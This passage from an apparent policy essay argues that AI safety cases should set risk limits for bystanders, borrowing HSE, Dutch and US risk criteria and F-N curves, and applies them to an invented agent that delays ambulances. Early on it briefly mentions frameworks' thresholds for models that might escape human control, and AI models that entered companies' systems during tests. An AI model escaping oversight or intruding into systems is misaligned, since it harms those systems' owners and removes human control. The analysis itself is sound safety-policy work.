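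Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also has no numbers for deaths or damage. It separates "severe" harm from a lower level, "significant" harm, which Google added in April. So far the lower level applies only to weapons and to models that might undermine human control. When a model reaches one of the higher thresholds, Google supplements its risk assessment with a safety case about the severe risks linked to that threshold. The safety case therefore has the same boundary as the framework and leaves out smaller harms to bystanders.

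The table compares some of the invented agent's harms with the definitions in the EU's AI Act, SB 53 and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

| Harm to third parties | "Serious incident" (EU) | "Catastrophic risk" (SB 53) | "Severe harm" (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A volunteer's wasted hours | No | No | No |
| Cancelled scan, late diagnosis | Yes, if the harm to health is serious | No | No |
| False emergency report, 1 death | Yes | No | No |
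| Flooded regional line, 10 deaths | Yes | No | No |
| National outage, 200 deaths | Yes | Enough deaths, but probably not the listed conduct | No |

None of these accidents threatens humanity or destabilises global systems, so none meets Anthropic's definition. Google's thresholds concern people who misuse a model, models that speed up AI research, and models that might escape human control. A faulty update that floods a phone line fits none of these. The known damage to the companies whose systems AI models entered during this year's tests is also far below $1 billion. The frameworks do track the hacking ability behind those intrusions, but they do so because it might enable far larger attacks.

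### Why companies use capability thresholds

Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose too much risk without extra safeguards. METR, which evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed such thresholds among the common elements. *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI applied one in September 2026. OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra therefore met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI could reach that decision without estimating how many people the model might harm.

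A risk threshold limits harm by its likelihood and severity. For example, a company might commit that its model will raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by no more than a fixed number of percentage points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider this the more principled approach because it concerns the harm that society cares about, for which a capability can be a poor proxy. Risk thresholds can also measure different dangers in the same units, which helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the limit in advance stops a company from deciding that a risk is acceptable after seeing an unwelcome estimate. A risk threshold also leaves companies free to find better safeguards as the technology changes.

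The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI reliably. Koessler and colleagues point to a lack of data from past incidents and a poor understanding of why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. A strict limit gives companies an incentive to produce low estimates. Thresholds also require difficult judgements, such as how much to value a human life.

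A further objection is that general-purpose models, like electricity, have countless effects that their developers can neither foresee nor be expected to prevent. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators should specify which effects count. They think risk thresholds may be most justified when a single event could cause large-scale harm and there is no downstream developer to hold accountable instead.

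They recommend that a company choose an acceptable level of risk, map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk would become too high. The company would then use that level as its capability threshold and rely mainly on it when making decisions. In 2024, however, companies seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was.

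Later that year, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reported answers from 166 of the 379 experts invited. Respondents generally agreed with this division of labour, saying that different types of threshold should serve different purposes. They also generally agreed that reliable ways to estimate risk were lacking and that companies might underestimate their own risks. The survey did not directly ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues admit that it may have implied they were.

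The biggest change since then is that the law now contains figures. But SB 53 gives a figure only for how severe a harm must be, and describes the required likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". OpenAI goes a little further in its framework for regulators, estimating both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but it does not publish a maximum acceptable probability. In September 2026 the company also called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes making this documentation a safety case as an aspiration.

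Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version dropped that commitment because the danger to society depends on every developer, and if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones might set the pace of development. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses the overall level of risk and explains whether it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The reports bring risk estimates back into the decision, but there is no fixed limit to compare them with.

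The lack of data is a serious objection to risk thresholds for catastrophes that have never happened, but a much weaker one for the harms bystanders are likely to face most often. Suppose the personal agent makes five million calls to clinics a year, and one call in 100,000 changes the wrong patient's appointment, for about 50 errors a year. If the errors are independent, chance alone would usually keep the yearly count between about 36 and 64, which is precise enough to compare with a limit. The developer would still have to find the errors, for instance by checking a random sample of calls against the clinics' records.

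A capability threshold would not protect these patients. An agent can cancel the wrong scan without any unusual ability, and a more capable agent might do it less often. For everyday harm to third parties, a safety case needs limits on the risk itself, although the companies have built their frameworks around capabilities.

### A test for including a harm

A developer can ask four questions about each harm on its list:

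1. **Cause:** Can an engineer trace a route from something the system does to the harm?
2. **Effect:** Can somebody measure the harm, or estimate it with a stated margin of error, across the whole deployment?
3. **Control:** Can the developer or the deployer make the harm less likely or less severe?
4. **Responsibility:** Is the cause still without another body that has agreed to control it and has the means to do so?

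If all four answers are yes, the harm belongs in the safety case. Otherwise, the developer can leave it out but should record the exclusion and the reason. Unlike OpenAI's five criteria, the test sets no minimum size for a harm and does not require it to be new or immediate. The developer considers size later, when deciding how much of each harm is acceptable.

The delay to emergency calls passes if the last question is read as asking who controls the cause of the harm. The developer can stop its agents from making the extra calls, while the emergency service can only cope with them. The developer therefore can't leave the delay out of its case on the grounds that the service is already responsible for answering its phones quickly.

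The cancelled scan also passes, unless the supplier of the clinic's software has agreed to require a date of birth before it accepts any change. The developer could then rely on that agreement, as long as it checked that the software enforced the requirement. The false accusation in an email passes too, because a court might award the employee damages afterwards but would not have stopped the agent from sending the message. A general loss of trust in the emergency line fails the test of cause, and probably the test of effect.

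### Where the test goes wrong

Asking what caused a harm favours companies that keep poor records. If an agent's calls leave no trace, nobody can connect them to a patient's late diagnosis. Reviewers should therefore ask what the developer could have traced with reasonable records. Even good records may not be enough when several companies' agents act in the same place. The volunteers who found agents' posts on public websites often could not tell which company was responsible. Each developer could then leave out of its safety case a harm that all of them had caused together.

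Harm to large institutions is easier to measure. A hospital can produce figures on waiting times, but the moderator of a small wiki may have only a rough idea of how many evenings they spent deleting spam. Fear and humiliation are even harder to measure. A developer can ask the people affected or accept a wide margin of error, but the test will still tend to miss harm to those who keep no statistics.

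The question about control gives developers a bad incentive to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy, and the developer can no longer correct or withdraw it. If the developer asked about control only after publication, it could exclude almost every harm the copies cause from the safety case. It should instead judge its control as it stands before the decision to publish, when it can still keep the weights private.

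Damage to democracy or public trust often fails the first two questions, and possibly no other body has taken responsibility for it. Lazar and Nelson could fairly object that the test leaves out some of the gravest harms because engineers find them awkward. If the case records the exclusion, a regulator can at least see that nobody has dealt with the harm, but the record protects no one until the regulator acts.

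The test also includes harms that do not belong in the safety case. If the personal agent finds its users a cheaper plumber, their previous plumber loses work. The cause is traceable, the loss is measurable, the developer could prevent it, and no other body has agreed to do so. Yet most people would call this ordinary competition. To exclude it, the developer has to judge which losses people are entitled to protection from, and the answers to the four questions do not determine that.

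## Setting a limit on the risk to any one bystander

Once a developer includes a harm in its safety case, it has to decide how much risk of that harm any one person may bear. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear power stations and rockets already limit individual risk, so the developer can use one of their limits. It has to check the units first, because "one in a million" can mean per year, per rocket launch or per lifetime. It also has to decide whose risk to calculate, because an agent with a million users can meet almost any of these limits on average while putting a few people in real danger.

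### British, Dutch and American limits

In Britain, the highest yearly risk of death that HSE treats as tolerable is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE considers a risk of 1 in a million a year broadly acceptable for both groups. For comparison, a person's yearly chance of dying from any cause, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100.

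The reasoning behind these figures comes from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), revised in 1992. HSE found that the highest risk large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted was around 1 in 1,000 a year, in jobs such as mining and roofing. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE then judged that the limit for the public should be at least ten times lower. It gave no calculation for the factor of ten, but noted that the resulting limit matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. Roads have become much safer since then, so the limit is now well above that average risk.

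HSE warns that the upper limits "rarely bite". An activity that dangerous usually causes wider public concern, which often matters more to the decision. HSE also derived the limits for the activities hardest to control, and most British industries do much better.

HSE is stricter about things that nobody has built yet. It adopted 1 in 100,000 a year as its benchmark for new nuclear power stations. It also advises councils against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would be above 1 in 100,000 a year, and raises no safety objection below 1 in a million. Refusing permission for a house costs little compared with making an existing plant safer. An unreleased AI agent is more like the unbuilt house because its developer can still change it cheaply. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 is therefore more sensible for it than 1 in 10,000.

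The Netherlands limits the risk of death at homes and schools near major industrial hazards to 1 in a million a year, according to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter. This is the same number as HSE's broadly acceptable level. The limit for existing small offices and other less vulnerable buildings is 1 in 100,000 a year. A lifetime at the stricter limit would shorten the average person's life by about a day.

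The American rules for rockets, in eCFR's *Safety criteria*, limit the chance of any one member of the public becoming a casualty to 1 in a million per launch. Casualties include serious injuries as well as deaths. For people who work on other operations at or beside the launch site, the limit is 1 in 100,000. The limits cover falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast, and the Federal Aviation Administration decides about any other hazard case by case.

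American pollution control uses "one in a million" differently. The Environmental Protection Agency applies it to the risk from a lifetime of exposure to a factory's discharges, according to the economics website Econlib. Spread over 70 years, that risk is 1 in 70 million a year. Econlib traces the number to the Food and Drug Administration's search for a figure essentially equal to zero.

| Rule | Person protected | Limit | Harm | Per |
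|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, upper limit | Worker | 1 in 1,000 | Death | Year |
| Britain, upper limit | Member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Death | Year |
| Britain, broadly acceptable | Worker or member of the public | 1 in a million | Death | Year |
| Netherlands, hazardous plants | Person in a home or school | 1 in a million | Death | Year |
| US, rockets | Member of the public | 1 in a million | Death or serious injury | Launch |
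| US, factory discharges | Person exposed | 1 in a million | Death | Lifetime |

A per-launch limit is of little use for judging a person's yearly risk unless the number of launches is known. If the same person faced the maximum allowed risk from each of 100 launches in a year, their chance of death or serious injury that year would be about 1 in 10,000. Limits per flight hour have the same weakness. If a drone company kept the chance of killing a particular resident to one in a billion per flight hour, flying 1,000 hours a year over the same street would bring that resident's yearly risk to 1 in a million.

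An AI company could make its agent look safe by reporting risk per call or per task. Those units help engineers compare two versions of an agent, but a bystander needs to know the risk from all the calls and tasks in a year. The safety case should convert every risk figure to a yearly one and state whether it covers only death or also injury.

### Why the limit is stricter for people who did not choose the risk

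The best-known evidence comes from *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), in which the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the benefits of various activities with the deaths they caused per person per hour of exposure. The public seemed to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones, according to a summary by the engineering consultancy Quest Consultants, *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*.

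Dutch engineers turned this idea into a formula while they were developing standards for flood defences. They start from a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, roughly what young men face in traffic, and multiply it by a policy factor, β (beta):

individual risk < β × 1/10,000 a year

The factor depends on whether people choose the activity and whether they benefit from it. TU Delft gives these values:

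| Activity | β | Choice | Benefit | Yearly risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain climbing | 100 | Voluntary | Direct | 1 in 100 |
| Riding a motorcycle | 10 | Voluntary | Direct | 1 in 1,000 |
| Driving a car | 1 | Neutral | Direct | 1 in 10,000 |
| Flooding | 0.1 | Involuntary | Some | 1 in 100,000 |
| Factory or filling station for liquefied gas | 0.01 | Involuntary | None | 1 in a million |

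The risks from flooding and from the factory are both involuntary, so the tenfold difference between their limits comes from the benefit. People behind a Dutch dike benefit from living in a prosperous delta, while the factory's neighbours get no particular benefit. For the personal agent, a non-user belongs in the bottom row. If the company could claim that everybody gains from cheaper services, non-users would move up a row and the company could impose ten times the risk on them. A reviewer should ask for evidence that the people exposed benefit, rather than the region in general.

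Starr's comparison and the Dutch formula both use the risks people already live with as evidence of what they accept. This is weak evidence of consent. A family may live beside a factory because it cannot afford to move, but an analyst using accident statistics would still count that risk as one society accepts. Starr himself cautioned that authorities or dogma can influence which involuntary risks the public accepts.

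People might demand stricter standards for involuntary hazards because these hazards also tend to be catastrophic. Later public surveys by Paul Slovic and colleagues suggested this, according to *Facts and Fears* (2009), a blog post about the research. If so, Starr was partly measuring fear of large accidents, which calls for a limit on societal risk instead.

There is also an ethical argument, which does not depend on what the public tolerates. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to have others put them at risk. Taken literally, this right would forbid almost everything, including driving to work, so Hansson allows exceptions when the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but each also gets to use the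 roads.

Nine million people in the personal agent's region bear its risk without using it. Some of them could gain from a wider exchange of risks, if they use other products that put the agent's users at a similar risk. But a patient who cannot afford any agent and depends heavily on the ambulance service is made less safe and gets little in return. On Hansson's view, the company cannot justify that by how much its users benefit.

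HSE made a similar point about dams, which endanger people nearby while benefiting people further away. Since individuals do not choose such risks, HSE thought society should decide about them through public discussion, representative institutions and the law.

### Can a stricter limit cost lives?

A strict limit can save some people but still increase the total number of deaths if it delays a product that prevents deaths or diverts money from a better safety measure. The people who die as a result are harder to identify than a bystander the product would have killed.

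In British nuclear power, for example, ONR's 2014 guidance derived a yearly objective of 0.02 millisieverts for people outside a nuclear site. It combined the broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million with a standard model of radiation, in which each sievert of dose adds about 5% to a person's chance of fatal cancer. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year from all sources. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), a report commissioned by the prime minister, argued that targets this low raise costs for no meaningful gain in safety. Operators treated the figure as a target, although ONR meant it to tell inspectors when to stop pressing for further reductions. The designers of one reactor added expensive ventilation filters whose effect was equivalent to one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit.

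The Taskforce pointed out that nuclear power reduces the amount of gas Britain burns, and that emissions from gas harm people's health. It did not estimate how many deaths the strict targets cause or prevent, so its report explains how a limit could do more harm than good but does not show that these targets do.

The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), promised that an expert panel would define the framework's terms for the nuclear industry by June. The government said it was not reviewing the framework itself. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September. In July, ONR (2026) proposed raising the off-site figure for normal operation to 0.1 millisieverts, which is a risk of about 5 in a million a year under the same model of radiation. ONR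 also wants to rename these figures "regulatory focus levels" so that operators stop treating them as targets.

Even if a strict limit led to more deaths overall, there would still be a case for limiting the risk to one person. Suppose the personal agent saves 20 users a year by noticing the signs of a stroke, and kills one stranger a year by delaying an ambulance. If only the number of lives mattered, society should welcome the agent. But if the stranger is always one of the same few patients, those patients bear all the risk of the delays for the sake of everybody else's safety. TU Delft describes individual limits as a matter of fairness, meant to keep anyone from bearing a disproportionate share of the risk, and leaves the total risk to other measures.

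This reply is most convincing for a limit that protects the few people at greatest risk, because the developer can often lower their risk without withdrawing the product. For example, the agent could ask its user to confirm before it calls an ambulance, or the developer could release updates to a few thousand users at a time. The reply is less convincing when a regulator insists on a further reduction for millions of people whose risk is already tiny. HSE's two levels fit this distinction better than a single strict limit would. Its framework also allows exceptions, such as letting emergency crews briefly take an otherwise intolerable risk to save lives.

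If a product saves many lives but cannot meet the upper limit, a government should decide whether to allow it. The company that sells the product has too much to gain from overestimating how many lives it saves.

### The average resident and the most exposed person

The personal agent's three accidents on the emergency line show how little an average reveals. Multiplying the frequency of each accident by the number of deaths gives the expected deaths per year:

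- False emergency report: 0.005 × 1 = 0.005
- Flooded regional line: 0.0004 × 10 = 0.004
- National outage: 0.00003 × 200 = 0.006

The total is 0.015 deaths a year, or about one every 67 years. Averaged over ten million residents, that is a risk of 1.5 in a billion a year, nearly 700 times lower than one in a million. None of the agent's users die in these accidents, and leaving them out of the average raises it only to about 1.7 in a billion.

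The agent passes so easily because the calculation averages the risk over ten million residents. It would have to kill ten residents a year to reach an average risk of one in a million, and 1,000 a year to reach HSE's upper limit for the public. The company could also lower the average by counting the population of the whole country, though this would not prevent any deaths.

Michael Barnes, who led a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station at Hinkley Point, suggested limiting the average risk to a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE thought the average was a useful check for managers but rejected it as a standard, because the result depends entirely on which workers the company includes. An operator could lower the average by counting staff who never work with radiation.

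Regulators instead calculate the risk to the most exposed person. For a nuclear site, HSE describes three hypothetical people: a child who is always in the nearest house, someone who eats as much of the most affected local food as anyone plausibly would, and someone who stays at the worst spot throughout an accident. One person would not cover all these exposures, because the child, for example, may eat nothing grown locally.

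For the emergency line, the equivalent might be a patient with a severe heart condition who often needs an ambulance and lives far from the next available one. Suppose the agent and the total expected deaths are the same as before, but half of those deaths fall on 1,000 such patients. That is 0.0075 deaths a year among them, so each has an annual risk of 7.5 in a million, which is 5,000 times the average. This exceeds the Dutch limit. In Britain it would fall in the tolerable region, where ALARP applies.

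The developer can also work backwards from the limit to the frequency of an accident. TU Delft calculates individual risk as the yearly chance of an accident multiplied by the chance that it kills the person. If five of the ten deaths on the flooded regional line are among the 1,000 patients, each patient has a 0.5% chance of dying when the line floods. With β at 0.01, a flood may happen at most once in 5,000 years:

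1/1,000,000 ÷ 0.005 = 0.0002 a year

The example assumes that this accident happens once in 2,500 years, so the developer would have to halve its frequency. Even then, it alone would use up the patients' whole risk limit, leaving none for false reports or national outages.

These results depend heavily on the invented figure of 1,000 patients. A real developer would have to ask the ambulance service which patients call most often and how quickly a delay becomes fatal for them. HSE asks only for the highest exposure that is realistically conceivable, so the developer could also overstate the risk by assuming a patient who needs the emergency line at every moment and dies whenever it fails. No real patient is that exposed, and the assumption would give a risk of more than 4 in 10,000 a year from the flood and the outage alone.

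Different harms put different people at greatest risk. In the earlier clinic example, five million calls a year lead to 50 wrongly changed appointments, and the average resident of the region has a 1 in 200,000 chance of losing an appointment this way. But suppose the mistake happens only when two patients at a clinic share a name, which is true for 1% of the calls, and the agent changes the wrong patient's appointment in 1 in 1,000 of those calls. If a man shares a name with a patient whose agent phones their clinic 50 times a year, he has about a 1 in 20 chance of losing an appointment, 10,000 times the average. Most lost appointments kill nobody, so a limit on deaths alone would not protect him, and the safety case needs a separate limit for non-fatal harm.

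Averaging over time can hide danger too. If the company releases four updates a year, and a faulty one can flood the line only on the day of its release, the risk on those days is about 90 times the yearly average. The draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* tells inspectors not to accept a justification that relies solely on averaging risk over a longer period. Operators have to assess each period of higher risk and show that they can recover if something goes wrong. ONR also warns inspectors about operators who keep extending a supposedly temporary risk. An AI company that releases an update every week could not call the danger after each release temporary.

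A company also cannot make a dangerous activity acceptable by spreading the risk over many people. HSE gives the example of an employer who regularly dismisses and replaces workers so that none of them is exposed for long. HSE assesses the risk to a hypothetical worker who stays in the job for the full period, so replacing the real workers does not lower the calculated risk. An agent that phones a different stranger every day raises the same problem. Each stranger's yearly risk may be tiny because the agent calls them only once, but the developer should still calculate the risk to someone who receives its calls all year.

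## Using F-N curves to limit accidents that harm many people

A limit on individual risk does not account for how many people bear that risk. TU Delft gives the example of a fairly safe car with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 of these cars, the fault kills about one person a century. If it sells ten million, the fault kills 100 people a year. The risk from each car is the same, but the public is much less likely to accept the second case.

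The car kills people one at a time, but a single accident at some industrial sites could kill many. Regulators in Britain and the Netherlands assess this societal risk by plotting an F-N curve and comparing it with a criterion line.

### Building a curve for the personal agent

An F-N curve shows how many times a year (F) accidents kill N or more people. Some points can come directly from records of past accidents. In Britain around 1990, a fire killed ten or more people about once a year, so F(10) for fires was about 1.

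For accidents that have not happened yet, engineers build the curve from scenarios, as TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, a textbook chapter, explains. The personal agent has three fatal scenarios: a false emergency report that kills one person, a flooded regional line that kills ten, and a national outage that kills 200. The engineer starts with the deadliest and adds the frequencies:

- F(200) = 0.00003 a year (the national outage alone)
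- F(10) = 0.00003 + 0.0004 = 0.00043 a year (the outage or the flooded line)
- F(1) = 0.00043 + 0.005 = 0.00543 a year (any of the three)

The curve looks like a staircase. No scenario kills between 11 and 199 people, so accidents with 11 or more deaths are as frequent as accidents with 200 or more, and the curve is flat between those numbers. Beyond 200 it drops to zero. Engineers usually plot both axes on a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the value by ten, so that one graph can show both accidents that kill one person and accidents that kill many.

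The area under the curve equals the expected deaths per year. For the agent, this is 0.00543 for the first death, plus 0.00043 for each of the next nine and 0.00003 for each of the last 190, which comes to 0.015. Multiplying each accident's frequency by its deaths and adding the results gives the same total. The area equals expected deaths only on linear axes, so readers can't judge expected deaths by eye from the usual logarithmic graph.

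A developer also has to decide what counts as one accident. Suppose a faulty update makes agents delay ambulances in ten cities, and one person dies in each city over the following month. This is ten accidents with one death each if the developer counts by place, but one accident with ten deaths if it counts by cause. Counting by cause is better for AI because copies of the same model share its faults. Counting by place could make deaths with a common cause look unrelated.

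### The British and Dutch criterion lines

A criterion line sets the highest frequency that a regulator will tolerate for each number of deaths. TU Delft gives the general form:

F(N) ≤ C / N^α

C is the highest permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The exponent α (alpha) determines how quickly the permitted frequency falls as the number of deaths rises. On logarithmic axes the formula gives a straight line with a slope of −α.

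The British line is based on a single point. In 2001 HSE proposed that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site should count as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of the industrial installations around Canvey Island, on the Thames. According to the reference work *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a proposal to withdraw planning permission for another refinery there prompted the study. Parliament discussed the results, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable.

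HSE has published different death tolls for a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The 1992 edition of its report on nuclear power stations, which ONR publishes online, gives 500 deaths, but a table in the same report gives more than 1,500 deaths or serious injuries. The 2001 document uses 50 deaths, with no explanation for the change. A line through 500 deaths would be ten times more lenient than one through 50, so a developer that cites Canvey Island should state which figure it used.

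HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major hazard sites and has since withdrawn, extended the 50-death point into a line with a slope of −1. Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the line is:

F(N) ≤ 0.01 / N

The guidance assumed that risks become broadly acceptable about 100 times lower. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) draws both lines from 1 to 1,000 deaths.

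The Dutch line for hazardous plants is much steeper, with a slope of −2:

F(N) ≤ 0.001 / N²

Dutch authorities normally apply their F-N line to accidents with ten or more deaths. They treat it as a reference rather than an absolute limit, so an authority may allow a plant that exceeds the line, but it has to justify the risk whether the plant is above or below it. At 50 deaths, the Dutch line permits an accident once in 2.5 million years and the British line once in 5,000, so the Dutch line is 500 times stricter.

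The table compares the personal agent's F-N curve with both lines. Only the right-hand end of each step needs checking, because the permitted frequency falls as N rises while the curve stays flat along the step.

| Deaths | Agent's frequency per year | British limit | Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.00543 | 0.01 | Not normally applied |
| 10 or more | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 200 or more | 0.00003 | 0.00005 | 0.000000025 |

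The agent falls below the British line at all three points, but it is far above the broadly acceptable level, so ALARP would still apply. It exceeds the Dutch line 43-fold at ten deaths and 1,200-fold at 200. The same risk estimates could therefore make the agent tolerable in Britain but far over the limit in the Netherlands.

Neither result shows whether the agent is safe enough. Both lines are for a single industrial site, so applying them here means treating a million copies of an agent as one site. HSE also warned that its figures might not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and an overloaded phone line differs from a refinery accident at least as much as those do.

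Britain has also applied its line less strictly than the word "intolerable" suggests. According to *Recent Developments in the Use of Societal Risk Assessment* (O'Donnell, 2009), HSE estimated that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites were above the 50-death criterion. In the withdrawn guidance, HSE described risks above the line as "uncomfortably high" and told inspectors not to enforce reductions in purely societal risk. It instead wanted operators to adopt cheap or reasonably priced improvements voluntarily, and to make larger ones when they replaced old equipment.

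### What the choice of slope means

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare. TU Delft calls this risk neutral. With a slope of −2, the accident must be 100 times as rare, which is risk averse. The usual argument for the steeper line is that the public minds 1,000 deaths in one explosion more than 1,000 deaths in separate road accidents.

The slope can change which design a developer prefers. Suppose the agent's developer could replace the national outage with smaller outages that kill 20 people instead of 200 but happen ten times as often. The expected deaths are the same, and the outages in both designs reach 60% of the frequency permitted by the British line. Under the Dutch line, however, the smaller outages exceed the limit 120-fold instead of 1,200-fold, so the developer has a strong reason to choose them.

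There is little evidence that the public is averse to large accidents because of their size alone. A literature review for HSE, which O'Donnell summarises, found that people respond more to the nature of an accident and the dread it inspires than to its size. They also want more prevention when an accident looks like a warning of others to come, or when a government or business may be to blame. A second study for HSE found some support for considering the size of an accident in the overall decision, but concluded that opinion was, on balance, against building an aversion to size into the numbers.

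Given these findings, the number of deaths is a poor proxy for public concern about AI. If an update to a popular agent killed three people, the public might reasonably take the deaths as a warning about every other agent built on the same model. Even a steep criterion line would give this accident little weight, because only three people died.

A better argument for a steep slope is that very large accidents cause harm beyond the initial death toll. Hospitals may be overwhelmed, for instance, and patients with unrelated illnesses may die. But a developer can estimate those deaths and add them to N. A steep slope also provides a margin for error where estimates tend to be least certain, which is for the largest accidents. The size of that margin is hard to see, though, because the slope also reflects a judgement about how much worse large accidents are. For an AI safety case, a slope of −1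 with an explicit margin is clearer, and a reviewer can challenge the margin directly.

### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. They criticize these lines, not the F-N curve itself.

A system's score against a criterion line depends only on its worst point. For each number of deaths, the system's frequency is divided by the permitted frequency, and the largest result is the score. A score above 1 means that the risk is intolerable. The national outage alone gives the personal agent its score of 0.6 on the British line.

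This can produce odd results. A hypothetical rival that causes 0.015 fatal accidents a year, each killing one person, has the same expected deaths as the agent, 0.015 a year. The rival scores 1.5 and fails. The agent passes, even though it could kill 200 people at once, because its expected deaths are spread over accidents of three different sizes.

The inconsistency is more serious. Two systems that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable together if their allowances are added. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a counterexample in which each system has a line of 1/N. One system has accidents that kill ten people, at a rate of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that kill 100 people, at a rate of 0.01 a year.

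| System | Frequency of 10 or more deaths | Frequency of 100 or more deaths | Permitted frequency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0 | 1/N | 1 |
| Second | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1/N | 1 |
| Both together | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2/N | 0.55 |

Each system scores exactly 1. Together, their frequency of accidents with ten or more deaths is 0.11 and the permitted frequency is 0.2, so the pair scores 0.55, but a consistent criterion would give it a score of 1. The pair seems to have room for much more risk, even though neither system has changed. If both accidents became 1.8 times as frequent, each system would be intolerable by itself, but the two together would still pass.

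This matters for AI because a company can easily redraw the boundaries of its products. It could present an agent's phone calls, emails and payments as three systems or as one, depending on which gave the better score.

Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm from accidents. An analyst gives each size of accident a number for how bad it is, multiplies that number by the accident's frequency, and adds the results. If the number is the count of deaths, the total is the expected deaths. Each system in the counterexample then has one expected death a year, and together they have two, so merging or splitting them doesn't change the total.

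The method can include an aversion to large accidents, but someone has to state how strong it is. If the badness of an accident rises with the square of the number of deaths, the national outage accounts for 96% of the personal agent's total, compared with 40% when every death counts equally. Both weightings are consistent, so the analyst has to defend the choice between them.

### Why engineers still use the lines

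In 2001, HSE accepted that the method had drawbacks but found it helpful when "used sensibly" and when little else was available. O'Donnell compares several measures of societal risk and finds no significant disadvantages in F-N curves. He notes Evans and Verlander's concern and cites a 1998 reply by the engineer I. L. Hirst, but does not set out Hirst's argument. He also points out that an F-N curve, unlike a single total, shows whether the risk comes mainly from frequent small accidents or from rare large ones.

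That is a good reason to draw the curve, but the objection to judging a system by its worst point still stands. HSE later moved some way towards Evans and Verlander's view. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to base their ALARP judgements on expected deaths, and gave 75,000 as the upper boundary. This figure matches the British line if the unit is one-millionth of a death a year, since the area under the line from 1 to 1,000 deaths is about 0.075 deaths a year. The personal agent's 0.015 deaths a year is a fifth of that.

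*CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI, defines risk as the expected size of the harm and gives each component of a system a budget for how much it may contribute. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, warns that this average can be small even when a severe outcome is possible, and calls for a separate stress scenario. The scenario needs stated assumptions but no probability. For the personal agent, the scenario might be that every copy phones the emergency line within the same ten minutes. The developer would have to show that the emergency service could withstand this, however unlikely it was.

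A developer can combine these methods. Expected deaths are the best basis for comparing two designs, because splitting a system into parts does not change the total. The F-N curve shows which accidents contribute most. A criterion line is useful as a trigger for closer examination, which is roughly how Dutch authorities use theirs. The stress scenario covers accidents whose frequency nobody can estimate.

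### Replacing deaths with delay, money or distress

TU Delft notes that N can be any measurable quantity, not just the number of deaths, and that engineers call the plot an F-D curve when it shows financial damage. But a quantity that is easy to measure can still be a poor measure of harm. For example, an engineer can tell little about a flood's damage to a wetland from the area affected without also knowing how quickly the habitat recovers.

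Delay to an emergency service raises a similar problem. The total delay is 1,000 hours whether 60,000 callers each wait an extra minute or 1,000 callers each wait an extra hour, but the second case is likely to kill far more people. Total hours of delay are therefore a bad choice for N.

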